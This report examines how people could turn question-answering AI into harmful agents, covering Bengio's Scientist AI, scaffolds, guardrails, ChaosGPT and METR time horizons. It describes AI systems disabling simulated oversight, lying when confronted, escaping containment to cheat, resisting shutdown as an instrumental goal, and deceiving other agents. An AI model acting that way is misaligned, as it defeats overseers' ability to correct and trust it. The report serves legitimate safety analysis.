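# How people could use capable AI to build harmful agents, and the open problem of preventing it

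## Tools, agents and person-like AI: the terms

Non-agentic AI, or tool AI, answers questions or makes predictions but pursues no goals and takes no actions itself. An AI agent pursues goals and takes actions. Some researchers propose building tools instead of agents, because many of the ways people could lose control of an AI begin with the AI having goals of its own. For example, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain observations and estimate probabilities. Such a design guards against goals that an AI acquires by accident, but it does less to stop a person who wants a harmful agent and may be able to build one from a tool.

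Suppose a company offers a system that only answers questions. It cannot send messages or spend money, and it keeps no memory from one question to the next. A user wants to ruin his former business partner. He asks what a person with that aim would do first, does it, types in what happened, and asks what such a person would do next. He repeats this for weeks. The system answers each question and stops, without pursuing anything. Yet the man and the system together behave like one agent, and probably a more competent one than the man alone. If he then writes a program that asks the questions and carries out the answers, the process can continue without him.

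Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe this route in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the paper that sets out Scientist AI, and add that a user could take it unintentionally. They intend their design to prevent accidental loss of control, and they write that misuse calls for further measures.

### What makes a system an agent

Computer scientists have never agreed on one definition of an agent. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven. The broadest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. Read literally, that includes a thermostat. A 1997 definition by Stan Franklin and Art Graesser is narrower and requires the system to act over time "in pursuit of its own agenda". A third, from Michael Wooldridge,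 requires only that the system act autonomously to meet the objectives its designers gave it.

In this report, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal. A goal is an outcome that the system's behaviour favours over the alternatives, whoever chose it. The definition includes goals set by someone else because the victim of a program that torments people on its owner's instructions is no better off if the program has no agenda of its own in any deep sense.

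Bengio, Cohen and colleagues make agency depend on three factors, each a matter of degree.

Affordances are the actions open to a system, such as sending messages, running code or spending money. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances. People can easily underestimate how many a computer program has. Even a program on an isolated machine has some if a human operator reads its output and might act on it. Internet access adds many more, since the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

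Goal-directedness is the tendency to favour one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program that ranks winning above losing is goal-directed. A classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) has no such preference if its training rewards only accurate probabilities, but a change as small as arbitrarily doubling the weight on one category gives it one.

Intelligence, in this scheme, covers learning, the use of memory, and reasoning from what the system knows.

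Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that an AI needs all three factors to pose the dangers they describe, so that removing any one would deal with most kinds of loss-of-control risk. Scientist AI is meant to have no goal-directedness, and its only "actions" are probabilities. But this reasoning doesn't help when the person using the system supplies what it lacks. In the business partner case, the user supplied the goal and the ability to act, and the system supplied the intelligence.

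Other writers break agency down differently but agree that it has no sharp boundary. In the OpenAI white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues use "agenticness" to mean how far a system can adapt to achieve complex goals in complex environments with little direct supervision. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, lists goal complexity and autonomy among the usual attributes and identifies a newer one, "temporal coherence", which relates to memory. Memory belongs on the list because an agent can't pursue a grudge for a year unless it remembers the grudge from one day to the next.

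### The parts of a present-day agent

Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. This ability lets it converse, answer questions and write computer code. What it has learned is stored as numbers called weights, or parameters. A prompt is the input that someone gives the model. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. Developers use it to make a raw text predictor follow instructions and decline some requests, but anyone else who has the weights can also fine-tune the model.

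On its own, a model takes in a prompt and outputs text. A scaffold is software that turns that text into action. It gives the model a goal and observations, reads the chosen action from the model's output, carries it out, and feeds back the result. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, lists memory, a computer interface and web browsing among the tools that scaffolds supply. The model doesn't need goals of its own. As Bengio, Cohen and colleagues explain, a scaffold can put the goal in the prompt at every turn, and even a model without fine-tuning will then produce roughly what a human with that goal would have written.

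An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives customers access over the internet, so it can monitor what they do and cut them off. This difference matters to a malicious builder, meaning a person or group that makes or configures an agent in order to cause harm. Such a builder can start from a model that someone else paid to develop. Bengio, Clare and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, but report that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model.

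### Person-like AI

An agent need not resemble a person. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) sets out three conditions an AI would have to meet to count as a person.

The first is agency, in a more demanding sense than the one above. Attributing beliefs and desires to the system must help to explain or predict what it does. Ward treats this as equivalent to the system adapting robustly, across a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. A program that can only play chess, however well, is not an agent in this sense.

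Theory of mind is the capacity to have beliefs or intentions about other agents' beliefs, together with the ability to use that capacity in language. Deception is an example, because deceiving someone means intending that they believe something false.

The third condition is self-awareness, which Ward splits into four abilities. The system knows facts about the kind of thing it is. It also knows that those facts apply to itself, and acts accordingly. The philosopher John Perry illustrates this with a shopper who notices that somebody is leaving a trail of sugar through the shop, then realises that he is the one doing it. The system can learn about itself by introspection, without relying on its training data. It can also reflect on its own aims and change as a result.

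Ward found the evidence on language models inconclusive. Some models outperformed people on some tests of theory of mind, but their scores shifted with the wording of the prompt. Models also showed signs of introspection, and Ward knew of no tests for self-reflection. Models have improved a great deal since, so these findings are a poor guide to what current ones can do, but the conditions are not outdated. Ward calls them necessary and perhaps not sufficient, because having a body and a stable identity may also matter. It is unclear whether many exact copies of one model running at the same time would be one person or many.

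*Person-like AI* is a less demanding term, meaning an agent with lasting goals, a model of itself and of others, and human-like conduct. Such an agent need not be able to revise its values, and we can use the term without deciding whether the agent really is a person. Theory of mind is probably the most useful item on Ward's list for a malicious builder, because manipulating a victim depends on tracking what the victim believes. Some human-like goals (aims familiar from people, such as status or revenge) also depend on it. Spite, for example, is a wish that somebody else be worse off, which requires some grasp of what would be bad for them.

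Whether an AI is conscious is a separate question, and the answer doesn't change the damage done by, for example, a blackmail letter the AI writes. Ward discusses consciousness apart from the three conditions, and Shavit and colleagues distinguish agenticness from both consciousness and moral patienthood, the status of a being whose interests count morally. Bengio, Clare and colleagues list deception and theory of mind among the capabilities that could help an AI escape control, and they define each by its observable outputs, without assuming anything about inner experience.

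Legal personhood is a separate concept, a status that the law grants and that allows a corporation to own property, sign contracts and sue. In 2017, as Ward recounts, Saudi Arabia became the first country to grant citizenship to a humanoid robot, but this had no effect on whether the robot had a theory of mind. Conversely, an agent on a criminal's rented server could be person-like in every respect and have no legal standing.

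### Four systems against the definitions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade AI systems from 0 upward on autonomy, efficacy (how far a system can affect its environment), goal complexity and generality. Their examples are older models, but they still show that a system can score high on one property and low on another.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
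| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Like AlphaGo, a chess program is an agent because it observes the board, acts on it and favours winning. Shavit and colleagues accordingly count Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov, among the earlier generations of agentic systems. A chess program is harmless because it can act only on the board. No one would call it person-like, and the same is true of the driverless car, which has the highest grades in the table for autonomy and efficacy.

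The chatbot is harder to place. It can act in the world only through a human, yet Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate its efficacy above AlphaGo's because its answers can influence what people think and decide. The man in the opening case exploits this ability. An ordinary chatbot is also not a pure tool. According to Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, fine-tuning a language model to follow instructions and win human approval typically gives it some goal-directedness, which is one reason they want Scientist AI trained differently.

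A coding agent is a language model in a scaffold that lets it read files, run programs and see the errors. It has all three factors of agency. The closest system in the table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, is graded one level higher than the chatbot on everything except generality. The two use different models, so the difference cannot be attributed to the scaffold alone. A coding agent is still not very person-like, because its goal usually ends with the task and it does not play a character.

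Companion characters, such as those of the app Replika, converse like a friend or a lover but mostly can do nothing else. Shavit and colleagues caution that people may perceive a system as agentic because it looks or behaves like a human, though agency requires neither. Some simulated characters can also act within a virtual environment. In a 2023 project by Park and colleagues, cited by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, the characters cook breakfast, form opinions about one another, remember past days and plan the next. If someone gives such a character a coding agent's scaffold and a goal that outlasts the conversation, it becomes a person-like agent with access to the real world.

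### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with AI. Loss of control is harm caused when an AI pursues aims its operators did not intend and they cannot stop it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction, separate from misuse. Shavit and colleagues similarly distinguish an agent's failures from its abuse. They also distinguish the developer who trains the model, the deployer who builds the system around it, and the user who sets its goal. A malicious builder with an open-weight model can be both deployer and user, and one who fine-tunes the model also takes on part of the developer's role.

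The headings overlap once the man in the opening case has automated his campaign. He tells the agent to ruin his former partner, which is plain misuse. A month later he tries to switch it off. An agent that is off cannot finish the job, so Bengio, Cohen and colleagues regard self-preservation as an instrumental goal, one that helps with almost any other goal. A sufficiently capable agent might lie to him about having stopped, or copy itself to another machine. It might also target the partner's relatives, if that serves the goal as he worded it. He intended only the original harm, but he can no longer stop any of it.

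Some laboratory evidence suggests that AI models given a goal can resist oversight without being asked to. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe experiments in which models, told to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and made false statements when confronted. This evidence is limited because the oversight was simulated and telling a model to achieve a goal "at all costs" comes close to asking it to resist. However, a malicious builder would be likely to give such an instruction.

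Some builders might want an agent that no one can stop. Bengio, Clare and colleagues accept that someone could design or instruct an AI to undermine human control, but consider it very uncertain how common such motives are. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues mention people who want superintelligent AI to replace humanity and might release a self-preserving system for that reason. By the definitions above, this is misuse, because the builder intends the harm, and it is also loss of control for everyone else from the start.

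## The case for building only non-person AI, and what it leaves unsolved

Several writers have argued that developers should stop modelling AI on people, though they disagree about which human trait to leave out. The philosopher Daniel Dennett wanted to leave out consciousness, while Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, wants to leave out the appearance of it. Bengio wants to leave out agency, which would also rule out agents that nobody could mistake for a person.

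Dennett (2019), in *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, asked for "an entirely new sort of entity", closer to an oracle than to a person, with no fear of death, no conscience, and no loves or hates to distract it. Part of his reasoning was that an artificial agent with little to fear from punishment could not make a credible promise, since people rely on promises partly because someone who breaks one can suffer for it. In a Cambridge lecture that June, he asked whether the goal of AI is to create smart machines or artificial colleagues, according to the abstract in LCFI's *The Margaret Boden Lecture 2019* (2019). He also thought tools could do harm. Conscious Entities' *Consciousness Not Needed* (2019), a commentary on his views, notes that he starts with dangers from AI that is not conscious, such as realistic fake video.

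In his 2025 essay "We must build AI for people; not to be a person", Suleyman, writing as chief executive of Microsoft AI, warned against "seemingly conscious AI", which would appear conscious so convincingly that people would campaign for its rights. He thought such a system would appear only if somebody engineered it, and that developers could do so largely with existing techniques. His restriction is narrower than Bengio's. It would allow a program that breaks into hospital computers, as long as the program did not appear conscious.

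In *AI Scientists*, a blog post from May 2023, Bengio described an AI modeled on a theoretical scientist who reads everything and never runs an experiment. Such a system could propose theories about diseases or the climate, and people would decide what to do with them. If a system that never acts can provide these benefits, society can have them before it solves alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want. Bengio suggested banning powerful autonomous systems unless their developers prove them safe.

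Bengio's next post, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, added a reason to avoid human likeness in particular. Evolution gave every animal a strong survival instinct, and the world could cope because no single animal was very destructive. Bengio argued that the same instinct could be catastrophic in a superintelligent machine (one smarter than people at everything), and that human-like machines could also fool and influence us. In *Introducing LawZero*, he asked whether it is still wise to imitate humans, including their biases and capacity for deception, as AI approaches human competence.

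Events have since strengthened the case, because agents have done harmful things that a system without goals presumably would not have done. Bengio's September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* discusses recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards "goals nobody had specified", such as launching cyberattacks.

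### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build such a system. It has received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

In the 2025 design by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, a world model proposes theories that would explain the data, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories. Bayes' rule sets the weight of each theory:

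P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory)

The first factor on the right measures how well the theory predicts the data. The second, the prior, halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down, so it favours simpler theories. Ten bits of hidden instructions would therefore divide a theory's prior by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. This is one reason the designers doubt that the system would settle on a theory with a secret agenda.

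The probability of an answer is then a weighted average:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, but only one predicts that a new drug is lethal. Averaging their predictions gives a substantial risk of death. A conventionally trained network might rely only on the other theory and predict almost no risk.

Human text is poor training material for such a system because people write to persuade, flatter and deceive, and a model that learns to continue their sentences picks up those habits along with the facts. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes LawZero's remedy, contextualisation. The training data would record that a certain person wrote "the Earth is flat" at a certain time, rather than present the sentence on its own. The record is true even though the sentence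 is false, and the system has to infer the shape of the Earth for itself. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) compared current methods to training an actor, who learns to imitate or please people, and said he would rather train a psychologist, who tries to explain them.

LawZero also wants training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it never rewards the system for what happens after people use its predictions. Otherwise, a system rewarded for long-run accuracy might score well by making the world easier to predict. The design also includes no memory between questions, so the system has nowhere to store a plan.

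Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a formal argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. They call a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind a safety filter, would raise the odds of some specified harm beyond a set limit. They then sort all possible predictors into bands according to how far each one falls short of the training target. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, and let C be the most by which training can multiply that share. Then, at every step of training:

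P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

For example, using invented numbers, if at most one in a billion predictors is dangerous and training multiplies that share by at most a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. R should be small because a dangerous predictor would have to understate harm consistently across many questions while remaining accurate enough to stay in its band. C should be small because training never rewards a step towards that pattern. Both arguments are plausible, but they concern a system that LawZero is still building. The paper lists what contextualisation must achieve but does not give a finished method for it.

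A trustworthy predictor could also serve as a guardrail that checks what another AI may do. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the predictor forecasts the consequences before the agent acts. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues apply a guardrail to the predictor's own answers. It compares the log-odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the log-odds if it withholds it. The log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm. If releasing the answer would raise that probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the log-odds rise by about 2.3. The system withholds the answer if the rise reaches a threshold that its operators have chosen.

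Predicting that an action will hurt someone doesn't require wanting anything, so a guardrail need not be an agent. But Bengio, Cohen and colleagues point out that it has to be at least as capable as the AI it checks, because otherwise the AI may find ways around it.

### What Bengio concedes

In the 2023 post, Bengio wrote that people could still build dangerous AI, through malice or by mistake, even if guidelines explained how to make it safe. He thought this especially likely where an unsafe system brings an advantage in war or business. He called this challenge mainly political and legal, and wondered whether the current world order was suited to it.

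Bengio's revised version of that post also shows how close an oracle is to an agent. It uses the name "AI Scientist" only for the network that generates theories. It calls the network that answers questions the "AI Agent", because somebody can ask it how to achieve a goal and then act on the answer. The 2025 design both generates theories and answers questions.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues describe two ways people could misuse Scientist AI. A user could get its help with a weapon, or with propaganda tailored to influence an election, without creating an agent. A user could also convert the system into an "unguarded agent". They propose that another copy of Scientist AI screen questions and answers, but they stress that technical measures alone can't deal with these risks and that laws and treaties are also needed.

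The paper makes the fullest case for non-agentic AI, but it leaves open the possibility that non-agentic AI will not be enough. Near its end, it concedes that laws and treaties cannot entirely remove the risk that hostile actors will turn a non-agentic AI into a dangerous agent, so humanity may need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself.

At Bengio's 2025 talk, a listener asked about people using a Scientist AI to build an agent. Bengio described how researchers might build a safer agent on top of one, and admitted that he didn't have all the answers. Another listener asked whether a superintelligent oracle would naturally become an agent. Bengio said that it would not, and that people would decide whether to turn it into one. His answer is reassuring about accidents, but it means the outcome depends on who makes that decision.

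LawZero's later work takes the same position. Fornasiere and colleagues write that Scientist AI "could still be misused" and that access will need to be restricted and regulated. For a public version, they suggest letting users ask only for facts and blocking questions about how agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do in the user's place. The theorem of Bengio, Richardson and colleagues covers only harm that originates in the predictor itself. It excludes deliberate misuse and the safety of agents that others build around the predictor. Fortune (2026) reports that Bengio worries even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", which is why LawZero has recruited a prominent board.

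The computer scientist Stuart Russell had run into the same problem with a different design. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* proposes agents that remain uncertain about what people want and therefore act cautiously. Russell then considers a villain who rejects this design because he wants to dominate other people and has no use for a machine that cares about their preferences. However well designed, safe agents and safe oracles protect people only from builders who choose to use those designs.

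### The argument in four premises

These concessions suggest a more general argument:

1. AI able to do great harm, if someone aims it at harm, will exist even if the leading builders make only non-person systems.
2. Someone can turn such a system into an agent, or build an agent separately.
3. Someone with access wants a harmful agent.
4. Prevention and defence will not stop every attempt before it does serious harm.

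Premises 1 to 3 support the weak conclusion that removing agency from the leading systems is not enough to prevent harmful agents. If these premises are true, the materials, a method, and a person willing to use them all exist. The strong conclusion, that serious harm will follow, also requires premise 4.

The same reasoning applies to forgery. A country can't protect its currency just by employing honest printers, because printing equipment exists and some people would like to print their own banknotes. But forgers won't necessarily ruin the currency, because banknotes are hard to copy and the police catch many of those who try. Bengio argues in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that once people know how to build superintelligence, someone could build a rogue AI, meaning an autonomous system that could behave in catastrophically harmful ways. He accepts that this doesn't show anyone will, then describes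 ways it might happen.

A person can therefore accept the weak conclusion and still be fairly optimistic, because good defences might stop nearly every attempt, or there might be few attempts. The weak conclusion is also compatible with Bengio's proposal, since a measure can be insufficient and still worth taking. But it does imply that a world of well-designed tools would need further protection from agents.

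### Will capable AI exist anyway?

The leading builders are not building only non-person systems. In 2025, when asked how to persuade the top laboratories not to develop agents, Bengio answered, "We're not going to be able to do that", and said that the companies' survival was at stake. Fortune quotes him describing agents as where companies "can make the fast buck". But premise 1 is the stronger claim that capable AI would exist even if he had persuaded them.

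One reason to believe premise 1 is that the proposal itself would make it true if LawZero succeeds completely. Fornasiere and colleagues want Scientist AI to be highly intelligent but have no goals. A system that understands disease well enough to find cures probably also understands it well enough to help someone spread it.

Capable models are also already in circulation. Nobody can recall an open-weight model from everyone who has downloaded it, and Bengio says it is impossible to stop bad actors from using such models. A new policy at the leading companies would apply to their next models but would not affect these copies. It also would not cover other builders, including military organisations, which may see an advantage in autonomy. These builders would be some way behind the leaders, but they would still have the published research.

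One objection is that a system that never acts will be weak. Correlation doesn't generally show which of two things causes the other, and scientists often find out by intervening, so an AI that can't experiment might fall behind one that can. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues reply that their system could calculate which experiment would best distinguish between competing theories, and people could then carry it out. Even if the objection succeeds, it doesn't help anyone who wants to deny premise 1, because it would mean that builders of agents pull ahead of builders of oracles, and the most capable AI would be agentic from the start.

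Premise 1 would be harder to defend if every builder made only narrow systems, such as a program that only reads X-rays. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues count this as another way to limit agency, since it removes general intelligence. Requiring it would be much stricter than anything Bengio, Dennett or Suleyman proposed, and society would give up most of what makes general AI useful. It would also come too late for the general models that people have already downloaded.

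Premise 1 is well supported if "great harm" means serious crime, but it remains a forecast if it means catastrophe. The 2026 incidents are evidence that existing systems can carry out cyberattacks that nobody asked for, and an agent whose owner did ask for one would probably be at least as capable. The incidents are not evidence that a current system could kill millions of people, and in 2025 Bengio said that the models powerful enough for the worst scenarios were not yet out.

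The premise is only that such AI will exist, which leaves open who can use it. If a few organisations held all of it securely, premise 3 would be harder to satisfy, because someone with access would have to want a harmful agent. That person could be an insider or a head of government. In the same talk Bengio worried that a couple of countries and a few companies might use well-behaved superintelligence to dominate everyone else.

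### Two restrictions and the builder they miss

A government that accepted the case for non-person AI could forbid powerful agents and permit tools, much as Bengio suggested in 2023. This rule would rightly cover harmful agents, but it depends on people obeying it. A company with offices, customers and a bank account has strong reasons to comply. However, a law against building an agent is unlikely to deter someone who already plans to use it for fraud or murder.

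A government could also regulate the tools themselves, for example by requiring providers to check who their customers are and to refuse dangerous questions. This would reach some people whom a ban would miss, because a criminal who uses a company's system has to get past these checks. But the rules govern only the tool, and a user assembles the agent outside it, from answers that may each look harmless. The rules also don't affect a builder who runs an open-weight model on his own computer, where no provider can check who he is or refuse his questions.

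Using both restrictions together would help, because regulated providers could refuse or report suspicious customers, and a ban would give the police grounds to act before an agent had hurt anyone. This would still leave builders who ignore the ban and don't need a provider. The number of such builders and the capability of their models matter more than the wording of either rule.

Another response is to question whether AI should be built as a tool. A tool leaves every ethical decision to its user, and some users have terrible ethics. An agent with good values of its own could refuse to help them, so it might well be safer in a criminal's hands than an obedient oracle. But building one means solving the alignment problem that Bengio hoped to avoid. Even then, Russell's villain could decline to use this design as easily as the others.

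### What the restriction still achieves

The best defense of building only non-person AI is that it would reduce accidental harm, even if people who want harmful agents could get around it. In the incidents Bengio describes, agents launched attacks without anyone having to want them. This kind of harm would become much rarer if developers stopped giving AI goals or training it in ways that produce them. Anyone who wanted a harmful agent would then have to build one deliberately, which takes effort, so fewer people would pose a threat.

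Restriction could also make agents easier to notice. At present, a company that notices a program working through its network may be seeing an attack or its own maintenance agent. If lawful agents were rare, an unexplained one would be suspicious. This advantage is limited because a builder can keep an agent hidden on private hardware until it acts, and when a person types questions into an AI system and carries out the answers, there is no autonomous program to notice.

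LawZero's own plans would reduce the advantage further. *AI Safety* describes an arrangement in which Scientist AI supervises an external scaffold that receives a goal, develops a plan and proposes actions. The complete system is a lawful agent, so if such systems became common, investigators would again have to tell good agents from bad ones. Keeping the goal and the supervision in separate parts makes the system easier to audit, but a malicious builder who controls all of it can change the goal and leave out the supervision.

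That limits the usefulness of the guardrail, which is probably the most valuable thing Scientist AI could provide. A guardrail works only if the operator installs it. A hospital that runs an agent to manage its records has good reason to do so, but a man who has built an agent to ruin his former business partner wants the harmful actions to go ahead, so he has no reason to install something that blocks them.

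However, the malicious person is often not the operator. When a customer uses a model on a company's servers, the company is the operator, and the customer can't switch off a guardrail that runs there. The guardrail could then stop a good deal of deliberate misuse. It would have to detect harm that builds up gradually, because a campaign against one person might consist of hundreds of questions that each add very little risk. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose a guardrail that can take past questions into account. But they assume separately that the total risk stays within its limit, because a threshold on each answer does not guarantee it.

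## How a system that answers questions can be made to act

Premise 2 is that someone can turn a capable question-answering system into an agent, or build an agent separately. Even if the system has no goals, someone can turn it into an agent without modifying it, by changing what goes into the questions and what happens to the answers.

### The formula

In his 2023 post, Bengio started from the probability that a question-answering network gives to each possible answer:

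P(answer | question, data)

The data stay fixed once training ends, but the question can contain anything the user likes. Bengio pointed out that if it contains a goal and some sensory measurements, the network can serve as a "goal-conditioned agent". Let g be the goal and o₁, …, oₜ the observations so far. The question is now what to do next, and the answer is an action:

P(next action | g, o₁, …, oₜ, data)

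Bengio and colleagues define a "policy" as an agent's strategy for achieving its goals, such as the behaviour of a network that outputs actions when given goals and past observations. The second formula fits that definition, even though it is only the first formula with a longer question. A complete agent also needs something to carry out the action and add the result to the next question as oₜ₊₁.

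Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and an early defender of tool AI, made much the same observation in the early 2010s and found it reassuring. He described tools and agents as two-step programs with the same first step, calculating the action that would maximise some quantity. A tool then displays the result to a user, while an agent executes the action. Karnofsky thought that programmers could nearly always choose the tool's second step. The essayist Gwern Branwen quotes this passage in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* to argue against it. If the steps are that easy to separate, anyone who controls the second step can have the program execute the action instead. AISafety.info's *AI may pursue goals* further concludes that "better tools will result in better agents".

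The user may not even have to think of turning the tool into an agent, because the tool could suggest it. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, imagines someone asking a tool for the best realistic plan that uses only his own resources, such as money, energy and influence. The tool is one of those resources, perhaps the most capable, so the best plan may well involve using it as an agent. The tool could recommend this without any wish to become an agent, simply because the plan would work.

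### Booking a trip

Suppose a woman in Lisbon wants to reach Porto before noon on Friday for no more than €40. She types this into a program, enters her card details, and goes to make dinner.

The program is the scaffold. It sends the model a question about which action to take next, along with her goal and a list of available actions, such as searching a timetable, filling in a form, paying and stopping. The model's answer is to search for trains on Friday morning. This answer is only text, so the scaffold matches it to an action on the list, runs the search, and puts the results into a second question. The results show a train at 7:00 for €44, one at 8:30 for €31 that arrives at 11:30, and one at 10:00 for €25 that arrives at 1 p.m. The model's answer is to book the 8:30, the only train that meets both conditions.

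The scaffold submits the form, and the website reports that the fare has sold out. The scaffold copies this message into the third question without needing to understand it, and the model's answer is to look for coaches. A coach at 7:45 costs €19 and arrives at 11:20, so the model's fourth answer is to book it. The scaffold pays and adds the confirmation to the fifth question, and the model's answer is to stop.

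The model gave five answers. It needed no memory between them because the scaffold kept the record and included it each time. The scaffold also called the model repeatedly and provided the means to act on its answers. The woman provided the goal, the money and permission to spend it, all in the first minute. Only she wanted to get to Porto, yet the system dealt with a setback she never heard about.

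The scaffold can be a fairly ordinary program, since the model does the difficult part. It would run the same way with a different goal, so a refusal would have to come from the model or from a company that monitors how its customers use the model.

### Small errors over many steps

Five steps are easy. A long plan is much harder because errors accumulate. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, every one of them has to succeed, and each succeeds with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that the whole plan succeeds is

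0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Now suppose the agent notices every failure and tries that step once more. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which has probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The chance for the whole plan becomes

0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

The effect is even larger for a worse model. If each step succeeds with probability 0.9, the plan works about once in 38,000 attempts. Retrying each failed step once raises the success rate to 37%, the same as cutting the error rate tenfold. But the agent has to detect a failure before it can retry. If a model that succeeds at 99% of steps detects only half of its failures, it completes the plan about 60% of the time.

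This arithmetic explains why agents built this way could be almost useless for a while and then improve quickly, as models became somewhat more accurate and much better at reading an error message. But the arithmetic is too simple to predict how a particular agent will do, because some mistakes, such as paying the wrong person, allow no second attempt, and because failures are not independent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Random slips would have produced mixed results on most of the tasks. Where the agent always failed, it probably lacked something the task required, so trying again wouldn't help.

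### ChaosGPT

Many people first saw the loop at work in the spring of 2023, through a free scaffold called Auto-GPT. It was meant to develop a business idea step by step. The user typed in a name, a character and some goals, and the program prompted a language model over and over.

In April 2023 one user gave the same scaffold harmful goals. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* lists them as destroying humanity, dominating the world, causing chaos, manipulating people and achieving immortality. The user assigned the model the character of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". The model was GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had built as a general-purpose text system, and the scaffold let it browse the web, read and save files, run code and consult other agents. The user set it to "continuous" mode so that it would run until it had finished.

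Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* reports that ChaosGPT then searched Google for the most destructive weapons and found the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear device that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It planned to tweet about the bomb to attract like-minded followers. It also recruited a second agent to research weapons, but that agent responded that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT tried to deceive the agent into helping, failed, and went back to Google. When Vice published its article, ChaosGPT's only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers. According to The Decoder, its plan also included keeping its manipulation within the law.

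The episode was a joke, or close to one, but it establishes something about premise 2. One person had assembled the goal, the observations and the actions from a free program and a commercial model. ChaosGPT lacked competence. Each step followed more or less sensibly from the one before, but it had no sound way to tell whether a step had brought it closer to the goal. For example, it read about a bomb from 1961, which brought it no closer to having one. Being able to retry doesn't help an agent that can't recognise when it has failed.

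### Where agents stand in late 2026

The best-known measure of progress since then is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled people to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long each task takes them. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

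In March 2025 the horizon of the best models was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that by November 2026 it had reached as much as 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks. They estimate that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. METR (2026) estimates that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

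METR stresses that a 27-hour horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent runs unattended, and that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human in the comparison is a capable outsider, such as a new contractor, who doesn't already know the project.

These figures apply directly to the conversion loop because METR always tests a model inside a scaffold. ChaosGPT had the same arrangement, with much worse parts. Models have changed so much since then that when METR re-estimated its horizons in January 2026, it left out GPT-3.5 and some other old models, partly because they would have needed significant changes to the scaffold.

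The time horizons themselves are less certain than the rate at which they double. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

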